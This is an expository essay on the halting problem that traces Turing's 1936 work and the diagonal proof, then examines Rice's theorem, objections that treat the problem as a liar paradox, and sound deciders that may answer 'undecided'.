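# The halting problem, deciders that may answer "undecided", and agents that predict themselves

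## Programs, halting and what Turing proved

The halting problem is to determine, from a computer program's text and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. No program solves it in every case. This result comes from computability theory, the branch of mathematical logic that studies what step-by-step procedures can do. The proof is a short construction that takes any candidate solution and builds a program about which that candidate is wrong. Versions of this construction arise wherever a system has to answer questions about itself. They are relevant to programs that may decline to answer and to agents whose actions depend on forecasts of those actions.

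### Programs as text

A program is a finite string of symbols, so another program can take it as input, as a compiler does. A program can also take its own text as input.

Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, worked this out before electronic computers existed. The machines he described, now called Turing machines, have a finite number of internal conditions and a tape of squares, each blank or holding one symbol. At every step, the current condition and the symbol on the current square determine what the machine does next. It may print or erase a symbol, move one square left or right, and change to another condition. The whole program is a table with one line for each combination of condition and symbol. Paulson (2022), in *On Turing machines*, stresses that Turing had in mind a person writing on paper at a desk and was not designing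 hardware.

Turing turned a table into text by numbering the conditions and symbols and spelling out each line in an alphabet of seven characters. The line "in condition 1, on a blank square, print 0, move right, go to condition 2" becomes DADDCRDAA. Swapping each letter for a digit gives 313325311. A four-line machine that prints 0 and 1 alternately, forever, becomes a 47-digit number, and anyone can recover the table from it.

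A universal machine can do the work of every other machine. It starts with the description of some machine M on its tape and reproduces M's run. The interpreter of a modern programming language does the same job. Turing's universal machine keeps a written record of the symbols on M's tape, the square M has reached and the condition M is in. In each cycle it finds the line of M's table that fits the latest record, prints a 0 or a 1 if that line requires it, and writes out the next record. These steps are all clerical, which is why Paulson suspects Turing thought it obvious that such a machine exists. Ken Moody at Cambridge later built a universal machine out of three kinds of instruction, and the whole design fits on a couple of slides.

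Results about Turing machines also apply to ordinary programming languages because the competing definitions of computation from the 1930s turned out to be equivalent. Turing proved that the lambda calculus, the definition proposed by the logician Alonzo Church, yields exactly the functions that Turing machines can compute. The Church–Turing thesis is the further claim that no effective procedure can compute any other function. Paulson notes that the thesis cannot be proved because "effectively computable" is not a precise concept.

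### Halting and deciders

A program halts if it stops after finitely many steps. In *The origins of the halting problem*, Lucas (2021) gives the examples of a program whose only instruction is to do nothing, which halts at once, and a program that prints 0 and then enters an empty endless loop, which never halts. Many programs halt on some inputs and run forever on others, but a programmer can always write the input into the program's text, so we can ask whether a program halts without specifying a separate input.

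A decider is a program that takes the text of another program and answers a question about its behaviour, in this case whether it halts. A decider is total if it gives some answer after finite time on every input, and sound if its answers "halts" and "runs forever" are never wrong. Either property is easy to achieve alone. A decider that always answers "halts" is total but unsound. One that runs the given program and answers "halts" when the run ends is sound, but it never answers if the program runs forever. Adding a time limit, say a million steps and then the answer "runs forever", makes this decider total, but it is then wrong about every program that halts after the limit.

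Solving the halting problem would mean writing a decider that is total and sound and returns only "halts" or "runs forever". Logicians call the problem undecidable because no single decider does this for all programs. For any one program, a correct decider does exist, since either the one that always returns "halts" or the one that always returns "runs forever" is right, though perhaps nobody knows which.

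### Why running the program settles only half the question

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. For example, 4 is 2 + 2, 6 is 3 + 3, and 8 is 3 + 5. A short program can search for a counterexample. It goes through the even numbers in order, starting from 4, tries every pair of smaller primes for each, and stops at the first number that no pair adds up to. Each check is finite, so the program halts if and only if the conjecture is false.

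If the conjecture is false, anyone who runs the program for long enough will see it stop. If the conjecture is true, the program runs forever, but running it never reveals this, because a program that will never stop looks the same as one that has not stopped yet. *The Goldbach conjecture holds for every even integer greater than 2* (Golan, 2026), a page that tests the claim in its title, reports that published checks up to 4 × 10^18 have found no counterexample, and that as of March 2026 nobody had proved or disproved the conjecture.

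The difficulty has little to do with the size of the program. *Hardness of busy beaver value BB(15)* (2021) cites a Goldbach machine with 4,888 states by Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson, and a later one with 27 that was unpublished at the time. In *27-state Turing machine and Goldbach's conjecture*, Leng (2024) announced a proof that the 27-state machine does what its designer intended, written in Lean 4, a language for machine-checked mathematics. The repository *goldbach_tm25* contains a verified version with 25 states. With two tape symbols, its table has at most fifty lines, yet no one knows whether it halts.

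A long run without stopping is weaker evidence that a program will never halt than it may seem. *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes?*, a fact-checking page by plusbeauxjours, gives an example, citing papers by Jan Büthe and by Kuok Fai Chao and Roger Plymen. The logarithmic integral is a standard formula that estimates how many primes lie below a given number. Up to 10^19, the estimate never falls below the true count, but mathematicians have proved that it does somewhere near 1.4 × 10^316. A program that searches for the first number where this happens will therefore halt, but only after running for longer than any physical computer could.

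A question is half-decidable (textbooks say "semidecidable") when some procedure confirms every case in which the answer is yes, but may run forever when the answer is no. Halting is half-decidable because a program that halts does so at some step, and running it to that step confirms the answer. Observation alone can't confirm that a program runs forever, because it would have to cover every step, and a finite observation covers only finitely many.

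Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing Prove the Undecidability of the Halting Problem?*, point out that a program that runs forever is easy to recognise if it is caught in an exactly repeating loop. The machine's complete configuration (tape, position and condition) determines everything that happens afterwards, so if a configuration occurs twice, it will recur forever, and a log of past configurations is enough to detect the repetition. This check misses programs that run forever without repeating a configuration. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the search program is one of these, since the number it tests keeps growing.

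Proof can sometimes show that a program runs forever when observation can't. A program that only counts upward never repeats a configuration, but it plainly never stops. Paulson gives a less obvious example, a program that searches for positive whole numbers x, y, z and an exponent n greater than 2 such that x^n + y^n = z^n. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem in the 1990s showed that this program runs forever. But if halting is undecidable, no single method can confirm every program that runs forever, so running forever is not even half-decidable. Given such a method, one could alternate its steps with those of the program under test until either finished, and the combination would be a total and sound decider for halting.

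Paulson also thinks Fermat's theorem makes undecidability unsurprising. With a halting decider, mathematicians could have settled a question that occupied them for centuries by writing a short search program and checking whether it halts. He acknowledges that this argument is no substitute for a rigorous statement and proof.

### What Turing's paper contains

Turing's 1936 paper does not state the modern halting theorem or anything equivalent to it, and the word "halt" does not occur in it, though textbooks usually credit the proof to that paper. The Open Logic Project's *The Halting Problem* does so without qualification, and Hamkins and Nenu list eleven such attributions from the literature, including one from a book by Hamkins.

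Turing studied machines that compute real numbers such as π. The digits of these numbers never end, so a machine that worked properly in his sense had to run forever. He called a machine circle-free if it prints infinitely many figures (0s and 1s) and circular if it prints only finitely many. A machine that reaches a configuration with no possible move is circular, and this is the closest his definitions come to halting. A machine that keeps moving but prints no more figures is also circular.

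Hasty readers take "circular" to mean "stuck in a loop" and "circle-free" to mean "halts", and Hamkins and Nenu suspect that this misreading caused some of the wrong attributions. Their counterexample is a machine that searches for twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by 2) and prints one digit for each pair it finds. If there are only finitely many such pairs, the machine is circular by Turing's definition, although it never loops and never stops searching.

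Turing used a diagonal argument over sequences of digits to prove that whether a given one of his machines is circle-free is undecidable. He also proved this for the problem of whether a given machine ever prints a particular symbol, such as 0. He then used the printing problem to reach his main goal, which was to settle the *Entscheidungsproblem* of David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann, by showing that no mechanical method can tell which formulas of first-order logic are provable.

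The circle-free problem is strictly harder than the halting problem. A machine is circle-free if, for every number n, it eventually prints n figures, and running it for a finite time cannot confirm this. Even a hypothetical device that answered every halting question correctly would not settle every case. Lucas gives a proof of this difference in difficulty, which the logician Emil Post had called almost certain in 1947. Proving that no program solves the circle-free problem is therefore a weaker result than proving the same for the halting problem, because the easier problem might still have had a solution.

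The printing problem can be translated into the halting problem and back. Any program can be altered to print a special symbol just before it stops, and nowhere else, so that the new program prints that symbol exactly when the old one halts. A program can also be altered to stop as soon as it prints 0 and otherwise never stop, so that the new program halts exactly when the old one prints 0. A decider for either problem would therefore yield a decider for the other. Lucas accepts the equivalence but insists that the two questions differ in content. If a machine starts by printing 0, the answer to the printing question is obvious, whatever the machine does next, but its halting question may be as hard as any.

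The modern formulation came later. Stephen Kleene's *Introduction to Metamathematics* (1952) states that no algorithm decides whether an arbitrary machine, started from an arbitrary situation, eventually stops. Martin Davis's *Computability and Unsolvability* (1958) usually gets the credit for the name "halting problem", though Davis thought he had probably already used it in lectures in 1952. Lucas found the phrase in notes by Hartley Rogers that were printed a year before Davis's book. Rogers had Davis's manuscript at hand and attributed the phrase to Turing. Davis defined a separate halting problem for each machine, which loses no generality because the halting problem of a universal machine contains all the others.

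Turing knew the halting version by 1953, if the computer scientist Christopher Strachey remembered correctly. In a 1965 letter to the *Computer Journal*, Strachey wrote that Turing had given him a proof in a railway carriage in 1953, but that he had promptly forgotten the details and had never seen a proof in print. Lucas takes this as a sign that neither man thought the 1936 paper contained the result, though a remark recalled twelve years later is weak evidence of what Turing thought.

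There is hardly any dispute about the documents themselves, only about how generously to credit Turing. Lucas concludes that the 1936 paper does not contribute the halting problem. Hamkins and Nenu reply, in effect, that mathematicians routinely credit people with results that follow at once from their work, so it is fair to write that Turing "essentially proved" the theorem. That seems right, because the step from printing to halting takes so little work. They are firmer about the short self-referential proof that students now learn under Turing's name. Nothing like it appears in his paper, and the earliest version they cite is Kleene's.

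## The diagonal construction, step by step

The short proof that students now learn begins with a table. Each row belongs to a program and each column to the text of a program. The cell where they meet records whether the program halts when it gets that text as input. Four tiny programs are enough to show the method:

- A is `stop`
- B is `loop`
- C is `if the input contains "if" then loop else stop`
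- D is `if the input contains "loop" then stop else loop`

The word `loop` makes a program run forever. A and B ignore their input. C halts on the texts of A and B, which do not contain "if", and runs forever on the other two. D runs forever on the text of A and halts on the rest.

| | Text of A | Text of B | Text of C | Text of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **halts** | halts | halts | halts |
| B | runs forever | **runs forever** | runs forever | runs forever |
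| C | halts | halts | **runs forever** | runs forever |
| D | runs forever | halts | halts | **halts** |
| Diagonal reversed | runs forever | halts | halts | runs forever |

The bold cells form the diagonal, where each program runs on its own text, and the last row reverses them. That row differs from A in the first column, B in the second, C in the third and D in the fourth, so it doesn't match the behavior of any of the four programs. In *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem*, Higuchi (2026) works through a smaller table of digits and points out that adding rows can't produce a match, because each new row differs from the reversed diagonal at its own diagonal cell.

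If the table covers all programs, the reversed diagonal is a row that belongs to no program. Georg Cantor used the same argument to prove that no set can be matched one-to-one with the collection of all its subsets, and his theorem implies that most conceivable rows have no program. A contradiction arises only if we assume a decider exists, because we could then use it to write a program whose row is the reversed diagonal.

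### The same proof as a program

Let `halts(p, x)` be a two-answer decider, meaning one that may say only "halts" or "runs forever". It takes the text of a program p and an input x. The new program is short:

```
diagonal(p):
    if halts(p, p) = "halts" then loop
    else stop
```

When `diagonal` runs on its own text, it loops if the decider answers "halts" and stops if the decider answers "runs forever". The decider is wrong either way, so no total and sound two-answer decider exists. Hamkins and Nenu give the proof in this form. A decider's diagonal program is one that asks the decider about itself and then does the opposite of the answer.

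Textbooks usually present this as a proof by contradiction, but it also gives a method for constructing, from any proposed decider, a case that the decider gets wrong or never answers. Take the earlier decider that answers "runs forever" about any program still running after a million steps. Its diagonal program must first simulate its own first million steps. Simulating a step takes at least one step, so the program cannot stop within its first million. The decider therefore answers "runs forever", and the diagonal program then stops. A copy of the decider with a high enough limit would classify this program correctly, but the copy would fail on its own diagonal program.

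A decider that simply runs the given program, and answers "halts" if the run ends, sometimes fails to answer but is never wrong. Its diagonal program starts by simulating itself, and each simulated copy does the same, so the program runs forever and the decider never answers. A decider that runs forever on some inputs is a silent decider.

The proof makes five assumptions, and each does its work at a particular place.

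| Assumption | Where the proof uses it |
|---|---|
| The decider is total | The call to `halts` must return before `diagonal` can act on the answer |
| The decider is correct | The last step compares the answer with what the program then does |
| Programs can be inputs | `halts(p, p)` passes one text twice, as a program and as data |
| Other programs can call the decider | `diagonal` contains the decider as a subroutine |
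| A program can invert the answer | One branch loops and the other stops |

Dropping any of these assumptions blocks the argument. It fails for the silent decider because that decider is not total, and for a decider that may answer "undecided" because that decider need not give a false answer about its diagonal program. In a language without loops or recursion, every program halts, so the decider that always answers "halts" is total and sound. Nobody can write `diagonal` in that language because its first branch needs a loop. The fourth assumption is weaker than it may sound, because the decider is a program and anyone who has its text can paste it into another program.

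### How a program obtains its own text

Strachey (1965) published a version in which the program takes no input. His letter to the *Computer Journal* supposes a function T that is true of every routine that terminates and false of every other, and then defines a routine P. In simplified notation:

```
routine P:
    L: if T[P] then go to L
    return
```

P jumps back to the test forever if T[P] is true and returns if T[P] is false. The proof takes only a few lines, though Strachey had suspected that it must be long or complicated.

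P refers to itself by name, but T needs P's text, and it is not obvious that a program can obtain its own text. No text can contain a full copy of itself plus something else, since it would have to be longer than itself, but a program can build its own text as it runs. Let R be a program that takes a text t, writes out the text of the inputless program "run t on the text t", runs the decider on that text and does the opposite of the answer. Now consider the inputless program "run R on the text R". When it runs, R writes out the text "run R on the text R", which is the text of the running program, so the decider is given the same program that called it.

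Kleene's recursion theorem generalises this trick. Let f be any computable procedure that turns every program text into a program text. Then there is a program e such that e and f(e) compute the same function, which means that they halt on the same inputs and give the same output when they halt. Higuchi proves it as follows.

1. For any text x, write a program q(x) that does the following on an input z: run x on x, and if this run ends with a program text v, run v on z. Writing q(x) is only a matter of assembling text, so it always finishes, even if running q(x) does not.
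2. Let b be a program that, given x, computes f(q(x)).
3. Let e be q(b). On any input z, e first runs b on b. This yields f(q(b)), which is f(e). Then e runs f(e) on z, so the two behave alike.

If f(e) is the program we want with the text e written into it as a constant, the theorem gives an e that behaves as if it contained its own text. Such a program can, for example, print itself. Higuchi includes a short Python program that does this using a template with a gap for its own quotation.

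The two texts e and f(e) need not be identical. If programs are numbered and f adds 1 to a number, f changes every number, but the theorem still guarantees that there are two consecutively numbered programs that compute the same function.

### Turing's version

Turing's 1936 proof also uses a diagonal, but his machine never reverses an answer. It concerns whether a machine is circle-free, meaning that it prints infinitely many figures.

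Turing introduced the reversing argument as a fallacious proof that the computable sequences cannot be listed. Given a list of all sequences that machines can compute, one can form a new sequence whose nth figure is 1 minus the nth figure of the nth sequence. If the new sequence were Kth on the list, its Kth figure would equal 1 minus itself, so 1 would be twice that figure and therefore even. The fallacy is to assume that a machine can compute the new sequence, which would require separating the circle-free machines from the others. Turing added that the argument, properly applied, shows that no machine can separate them. He thought this proof perfectly sound, but feared that it might leave readers feeling that "there must be something wrong". Hamkins and Nenu's sketch of Turing's proof reverses the digits, so it follows the version that he set aside.

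In the proof he chose, Turing supposes there is a tester that marks any machine's description "s" if the machine is circle-free and "u" if it is circular. He combines the tester with his universal machine to make a machine H, which goes through the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, skipping any that do not describe a circle-free machine. When H reaches the rth number that does, it runs the machine described until r figures have appeared, then copies the rth as the next figure of its own output.

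H is circle-free if the tester works. Every test ends, and every machine that passes prints infinitely many figures, so H can always compute the figure it needs. H also has a number, K, and eventually reaches it. The verdict on K can't be "u", because H is circle-free.

Suppose the verdict is "s" and K is the seventh number to pass. H has printed six figures and must now find the seventh figure of machine number K, which is H itself, so it starts simulating itself. The simulated H prints six figures, reaches K, gets the verdict "s" and starts another simulation. Each simulation waits for the next one to produce the seventh figure, so that figure never appears. H is therefore circular and the verdict "s" is false as well, so the tester cannot exist.

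The modern `diagonal` does the opposite of the answer it gets, whereas H acts as if the tester's verdict were correct. If the verdict on its own number is "s", H simulates itself to read off a figure, as it would for any circle-free machine. It gets stuck because the figure it needs is the one it is about to print, though it could have reproduced any of the first six. If the verdict were "u", H would skip its own number and go on printing, which would make it circle-free. H's behavior contradicts the verdict in both cases, even though H has no instruction to invert it.

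Turing could have reached the halting theorem with a small change to his argument. The reversing argument only needs the nth machine on the list to print at least n figures. Hamkins and Nenu point out that a decider for whether a machine prints at least n figures would therefore be enough for the contradiction, and that this question is equivalent to the halting problem.

### Rice's theorem

Besides whether a program halts, people may want to know whether it always returns zero, whether it ever outputs a negative number, or whether it computes the same function as another program. Rice's theorem, which H. G. Rice published in 1953, covers all of these questions. It states that no total and sound decider exists for any non-trivial property that depends only on the function a program computes. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it.

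The proof turns a decider for the property into a decider for halting. Consider a program that runs forever on every input, and suppose first that it lacks the property. Since the property is non-trivial, some program G has it. To find out whether an arbitrary inputless program p halts, write a new program:

```
test(z):
    run p and ignore its result
    run G on z
```

If p halts, `test` computes the same function as G and has the property. If p runs forever, `test` never reaches its second line, so it computes the same function as the program that always runs forever, and it lacks the property. We could therefore use a decider for the property to find out whether p halts, without running `test`. If the program that always runs forever has the property, the same argument works with a G that lacks it and the answers swapped.

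Higuchi applies this reduction to the question of whether a program always returns zero. In this case G is "output 0", so `test` returns zero on every input if p halts and never returns if p does not.

The recursion theorem also gives a direct proof. It lets us write a program that obtains its own text and runs the supposed decider on that text to test for the property. If the decider answers "yes", the program behaves like one that lacks the property, and if it answers "no", like one that has it, so the decider is wrong either way.

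Rice's theorem does not cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it contains a certain character, or about how the program runs, such as whether it stops within a hundred steps. A decider can answer the second question by running the program for a hundred steps. The theorem also does not rule out a decider that answers correctly for many particular programs.

### Is the halting question a liar paradox?

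Strachey ended his letter by concluding that the function T cannot exist. According to a blog post by egdaylight, several readers, including H. G. ApSimon, disagreed with him in the journal's next volume. Taken literally, Strachey's conclusion goes too far. His proof rules out a program that computes T, but a mathematical function can exist even if no program computes it.

Eric Hehner, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, doubts that there is any such function to compute. In *Epimenides, Gödel, Turing* (2020), he compares the halting problem to the sentence "This sentence is false", which is true exactly when it is false, so neither truth value fits. He then defines a constant `halts`, which should be true if the procedure `twist` terminates and false otherwise. The body of `twist` is `if halts then twist`, so it calls itself forever if `halts` is true and ends at once if `halts`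 is false. Both values are therefore wrong. Hehner concludes that the specification is inconsistent and that this has nothing to do with the limits of computation. In his view, letting `halts` take other programs as inputs only hides the inconsistency among harmless cases.

He supports this with a procedure called `straight`, which terminates if the decider answers that it terminates and runs forever if the decider answers that it runs forever. Either answer would be correct, so the specification does not determine which to give. He also applies the diagonal argument to "calumation", a word he made up, and finds that this meaningless property would be incomputable too. This is less absurd than it sounds, because the diagonal argument does not depend on what a property means. Rice's theorem is general for the same reason, although it requires that some programs have the property and others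 lack it.

Stoddart (2019), in *The Halting Paradox*, defends Hehner using a language of only three programs. `Skip` halts, `Loop` runs forever, and S is `if H(S) then Loop`, where H is the halting test for all three. Stoddart tries to write down H's correct answers. `Skip` gets "true" and `Loop` gets "false", but neither value works for S. He infers that H has no consistent specification and that S does not exist even as a concept.

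These examples leave out the code of the decider. S calls H, so until someone supplies H, S is an unfinished program and has no behaviour to describe. Once H is an actual program, the missing entry can be filled in:

| What H does when S calls it | What S does | Correct entry for S |
|---|---|---|
| returns true | runs forever | false |
| returns false | halts | true |
| never returns | runs forever | false |

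A correct entry exists in every row, though H never returns it when S calls H. Another program can return it, if only because someone has stored the answer in that program. For example, the million-step decider's diagonal program halts, and a decider with a higher limit reports this correctly. `straight` also has one definite behaviour once the decider is fixed, and any decider that answers happens to be right about it.

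Hehner replies that a programmer can work out what `twist` does from the specification of `halts` alone, without seeing its code. This reasoning is sound only if some code meets the specification. Otherwise, the specification describes no part that `twist` could contain, and nothing follows about what `twist` does. In *Halting Still Standing*, Huizing, Kuiper and Verhoeff (2010) found a related gap in an earlier version of Hehner's argument, which assumes without saying so that the equation defining the contradictory specification has a solution. They argue that this gap does not affect the ordinary proof about programs. An equation may have no solution, but a complete program always does something when it runs.

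Stoddart also concedes that Turing's digit-reversing sequence has a consistent specification, although no machine computes it. This undermines his case, because the specification relies on there being a definite fact about whether each machine prints infinitely many figures. For any program, we can build a machine that runs it silently and then prints zeros forever if the program halts. This machine prints infinitely many figures exactly when the program halts. So if there is a definite fact about whether each machine prints infinitely many figures, there is also a definite fact about whether each program halts.

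The liar sentence has no counterpart to the missing code. Its word "false" is supposed to apply correctly to every sentence, including the liar sentence itself, but no definite rule determines how to apply it. When logicians supply a rule, the paradox becomes a theorem much like the one about halting. Alfred Tarski's result, as Higuchi states it, is that no consistent theory of the usual kind that extends basic arithmetic contains a formula that works as a truth test for all sentences of its own language. For any candidate formula, the diagonal method yields a sentence provably equivalent to "the formula does not hold of this sentence". That sentence is either true or false of the natural numbers, and the formula gives the wrong answer for it. A stronger language can have a correct truth test for the weaker one.

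Hehner is right that the two constructions have the same shape, but it does not follow that the halting question is ill-defined. Turing may even have found his proof by experimenting with Jules Richard's paradox about numbers definable in English, according to an argument by Peter Millican that Hamkins and Nenu report. "Definable in English" is too vague to support a proof, but Turing's "computable by a machine" is precise, so the contradiction counts against one specific assumption, that a machine can pick out the circle-free machines.

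Similar objections still appear. *Paradoxes Are Not Contradictions* (2026) claims that a paradox is a logically valid structure and therefore no reason to reject the assumption of a universal decider. But the proof shows that any actual decider that answers is wrong about the program, because the program does the opposite of what the decider says it will do.

### Deciders written in another language

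In *Problems with the Halting Problem*, Hehner argued that the definition of the halting function must be either incomplete or inconsistent. He narrowed this claim in a 2020 paper, arguing that the inconsistency arises only when we require a program to decide halting for all programs in its own language. A program in a different language might succeed.

The claim rests on Hehner's distinction between objective and subjective specifications. A specification is objective if it requires the same behaviour from everyone who carries it out, and subjective otherwise. "What is your name?" is subjective in this sense, though it isn't vague. His most telling example is the question "Can Carol correctly answer 'no' to this question?" If Carol answers "no", she denies that her answer can be correct. If she answers "yes", she implies that "no" would have been correct. But Dave can correctly answer "no".

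The comparison with Carol and Dave fits the diagonal program of a single decider, because that decider cannot answer correctly and another program can. Hehner extends the comparison to all programs at once, suggesting that a Python program might decide halting for every Pascal program. A Pascal program cannot call a Python program, so no Pascal program could run this decider on itself and do the opposite of what it predicts. Hehner prefers this possibility to the standard view because he sees no inconsistency in it, which he calls a weak reason.

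The usual reply is to translate the decider. If the Python program exists, a Pascal program `twist` can use a Python interpreter, also written in Pascal, to run it on `twist`'s own text. The interpreter returns the same answer the Python program would, and `twist` does the opposite. The Python program is therefore wrong about `twist`, even though `twist` never calls it directly.

Hehner anticipates this and answers that translation may not preserve the behaviour of a program that meets a subjective specification. His example is the question "Is the program answering this question a Pascal program?" A Python program that prints "no" is right, but its Pascal translation, which also prints "no", is wrong. The correct answer changes because the question is about whichever program is answering. Whether `twist` halts, however, is a question about one fixed text, and its answer doesn't depend on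 which program gives it, so a translation that preserves the output also preserves whether the output is correct.

Hehner would need the Python program and its translation to give different answers about the same text. This can happen only if the program reads something besides its input, such as the name of the language it runs in. An interpreter can supply the value the program would have read originally. Hehner also imagines two identical, disconnected computers, C and D, and a program that tests for halting. The program gives correct answers about C's programs when it runs on D but fails when it runs on C, which he admits is counter-intuitive. His programs look each other up by name in a dictionary stored on the computer, so one name could stand for different texts on C and D. If the programs receive the full text instead, the same program with the same input gives the same answer on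 both computers.

Stoddart's repaired halting test also depends on more than its input. It checks whether it was called from inside its diagonal program, and if so it stops with an error message. When called from anywhere else, it correctly answers that the diagonal program does not terminate. The check offers no protection in a full programming language, because someone can copy the test, remove the check and build a diagonal program around the copy.

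An outside program can decide halting when it has resources that the programs under test lack. Stoddart describes a computer with n bits of memory, which can be in at most 2^n states. A monitor with n additional bits can count the program's steps. If the program has not halted after 2^n steps, it must have returned to an earlier state and will never halt. Deciding from inside can fail even when the language is weak. Huizing, Kuiper and Verhoeff, in *Generalizations of Rice's Theorem*, describe a weak programming language for which halting is decidable, though not by any program in that language. Bergstra and Middelburg (2009), in *Autosolvability of Halting Problem Instances for Instruction Sequences*, show that requiring a program of a certain kind to solve the halting problem for all programs of that kind is enough to produce a contradiction.

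Python has no such advantage over Pascal, because each can run an interpreter for the other, given unlimited memory. By the Church–Turing thesis, the same holds for any other general-purpose language proposed for the decider.

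## What changes when the decider may answer "undecided"

No total and sound two-answer decider exists, so people who build program-checking tools settle for a weaker requirement. *Proving Program Termination* (Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko, 2011) restates the task so that a tool may return "unknown", but any verdict it gives must be right. *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem* (Valmari, 2013) calls a halting decider of this kind a three-way tester. It is a three-answer decider, which always finishes and says "halts", "runs forever" or "undecided".

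### The proof with a third answer

Let D be a sound three-answer decider. When D answers "undecided", a diagonal program for D must either stop or loop, so we write one program of each kind. Each begins by building its own text and running D on it.

```
stopper:
    answer = D(own text)
    if answer = "halts" then loop
    else stop

looper:
    answer = D(own text)
    if answer = "runs forever" then stop
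    else loop
```

| Answer from D | What `stopper` does | What `looper` does | Is the answer false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "halts" | runs forever | runs forever | yes |
| "runs forever" | halts | halts | yes |
| "undecided" | halts | runs forever | no |

D is sound, so it can't return "halts" or "runs forever" for either program. D is also total, so it must return an answer, which leaves only "undecided". This causes no contradiction, because nothing either program does can make "undecided" false.

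Both programs still either stop or run forever, and an outsider can find out which. The outsider runs D on the text of `stopper`, gets "undecided", and sees from the code that `stopper` stops after that answer. The same procedure shows that `looper` runs forever, which nobody could learn by watching it run. The outsider doesn't have to trust D, because the code determines what happens after each of the three answers.

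D can't use this method, because the method is to wait for D to finish. If D simulates `stopper`, the simulated `stopper` runs D on the same text, and that D simulates `stopper` again, which is the same regress that occurs with Turing's machine H. A step limit inside D ends the regress, but D then returns "undecided" before the simulated `stopper` reads an answer.

### No decider is the largest

A programmer can write the outsider's findings into a new decider:

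```
D2(p):
    if p is the text of stopper then answer "halts"
    if p is the text of looper then answer "runs forever"
    otherwise answer D(p)
```

D2 is total and sound. Its coverage, the set of programs on which it answers something other than "undecided", contains all of D's coverage plus two more programs. But D2 has its own pair of diagonal programs, which run D2 where the old pair ran D. Their texts therefore differ from those of the old pair, and D2 answers "undecided" on both. Adding them gives D3, and so on. Every sound three-answer decider therefore has a sound extension, and none has the largest coverage. A program can produce the text of D2 from the text of D, so the extension takes no insight.

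Valmari generalizes this step. He takes any program that the tester fails on and adds the correct answer for it, even if nobody knows what it is. This proves that a better tester exists but doesn't always show how to write it, whereas the correct answers for `stopper` and `looper` are known. He concludes that every tester fails on infinitely many programs and that no program defeats every tester. A program is therefore "undecided" only relative to a particular decider. For example, D fails on `stopper`, but D2 settles it with a one-line comparison.

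There is a shorter proof that D leaves infinitely many programs undecided. If there were only finitely many, a finite table could hold the right answer for each. A decider that checked the table first and otherwise ran D would be total and sound and would never answer "undecided", which the diagonal construction rules out. The argument works even if nobody knows which answers belong in the table, since one of the possible tables is correct. We can also construct infinitely many undecided programs by adding one, two, three or more idle instructions to the start of `stopper` and having each version run D on its own altered text. These versions all halt, and padding `looper` in the same way gives infinitely many undecided programs that run forever.

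Two sound deciders never contradict each other, so one can run both and use any verdict that either gives, which covers everything that either covers. Even infinitely many extensions can be combined. The diagonal programs of D, D2, D3 and so on keep getting longer, because each contains the text of its decider, which contains the previous pair. One can therefore check whether a given text belongs to the sequence by generating pairs until they are longer than that text. This check always ends, so one total decider can cover everything that D, D2, D3 and all the later ones cover. That decider is also a program with a text, so it has its own `stopper` and `looper`.

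### Why "undecided" can't be a label for paradoxes

The third answer may seem rare and harmless, since ordinary programs don't run a decider on themselves and then do the opposite. Perhaps a decider could settle all ordinary programs and keep its third answer, renamed "paradox", for programs written to contradict it.

Suppose D did this, so that it said "paradox" only when both other answers would be false. For any program p, consider:

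```
delayed:
    run p and ignore its result
    answer = D(own text)
    if answer = "halts" then loop
    else stop
```

If p halts, `delayed` then runs D and does the opposite of what it answers, so D must answer "paradox". If p runs forever, `delayed` never reaches its second line, so it runs forever regardless of D's answer. It is then not paradoxical, and D must answer "runs forever". We could therefore find out whether any program p halts by writing the matching `delayed` and running D on it. This would solve the halting problem, so no such D exists.

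This argument also shows that a real, sound three-answer decider must answer "undecided" about `delayed` for some programs p that run forever, even though `delayed` never consults the decider in those cases.

Reserving "undecided" for programs whose text contains a copy of the decider fails because a programmer can disguise the copy. The programmer can rename the variables, which changes the text but not the answers, store the decider in encrypted form and have the program decode it while running, or translate the decider into an invented language and include an interpreter for that language. If D recognises only plain copies of itself, it will give a wrong verdict on a diagonal program that contains a disguised copy.

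Better detection does not help in general. For any mechanical method of rewriting programs that preserves whether they halt, D must answer "undecided" on infinitely many of the rewritten programs. If there were only finitely many, we could store the correct answers for them in a table. We could then decide whether any program halts by rewriting it and using the table or D on the result, but no algorithm can decide this for every program.

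In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich, completing work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, proved a theorem that lets us rewrite any program as a polynomial equation that has a whole-number solution exactly when the program halts. Every sound three-answer decider is therefore undecided about infinitely many programs that only try whole numbers in an equation and stop at the first solution. The label might still fit some of these programs if they consult the decider in an encoded form, but that would depend on what the numbers encode, and no program can test for it in every case.

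### Soundness alone is worth little

A decider that answers "undecided" for every program is total and sound. Its `stopper` stops and its `looper` loops, but its answers give no information about whether any program halts. Cook and colleagues likewise note that a tool could solve their restated problem by always returning "unknown". Sound deciders therefore differ in coverage, and how much coverage a decider can achieve is a separate, partly empirical question.

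Valmari describes a much better decider that is still simple. Let n be the combined length of the program and its input. The decider simulates the program for at most 9^(9^n) steps. It answers "halts" if the program stops in that time, "runs forever" if a complete configuration repeats, and "undecided" otherwise. The decider is impractical, since the limit is already about 2 × 10^77 steps for n = 2. Any program that halts but gets the answer "undecided" must run for more steps than the limit. The decider's own `stopper` does so, for the same reason as the diagonal program of the million-step decider.

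Replacing every "undecided" with "halts", or every one with "runs forever", produces a two-answer decider that is wrong about some programs. The diagonal construction also shows that no decider can do some easier tasks, such as consistent guessing, where the decider predicts a program's yes-or-no output and may give either answer if the program never stops.

### When the decider stays silent

Valmari notes that a three-answer decider can be turned into a silent one by making it loop forever instead of answering "undecided". Some tools are silent without this change. An article in Communications of the ACM pointed out that the method of Cook and colleagues for proving termination is not guaranteed to terminate.

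A silent decider can give the right answer about every program that halts. It simulates the program under test while it works on its answer, and answers "halts" if the program stops first. It fails only on programs that run forever. No sound three-answer decider can do as well, because its `stopper` halts and the decider doesn't answer "halts" for it. So no time limit computed from the program's text can turn this silent decider into a three-answer decider with the same coverage, because some correct "halts" answers would arrive after the limit.

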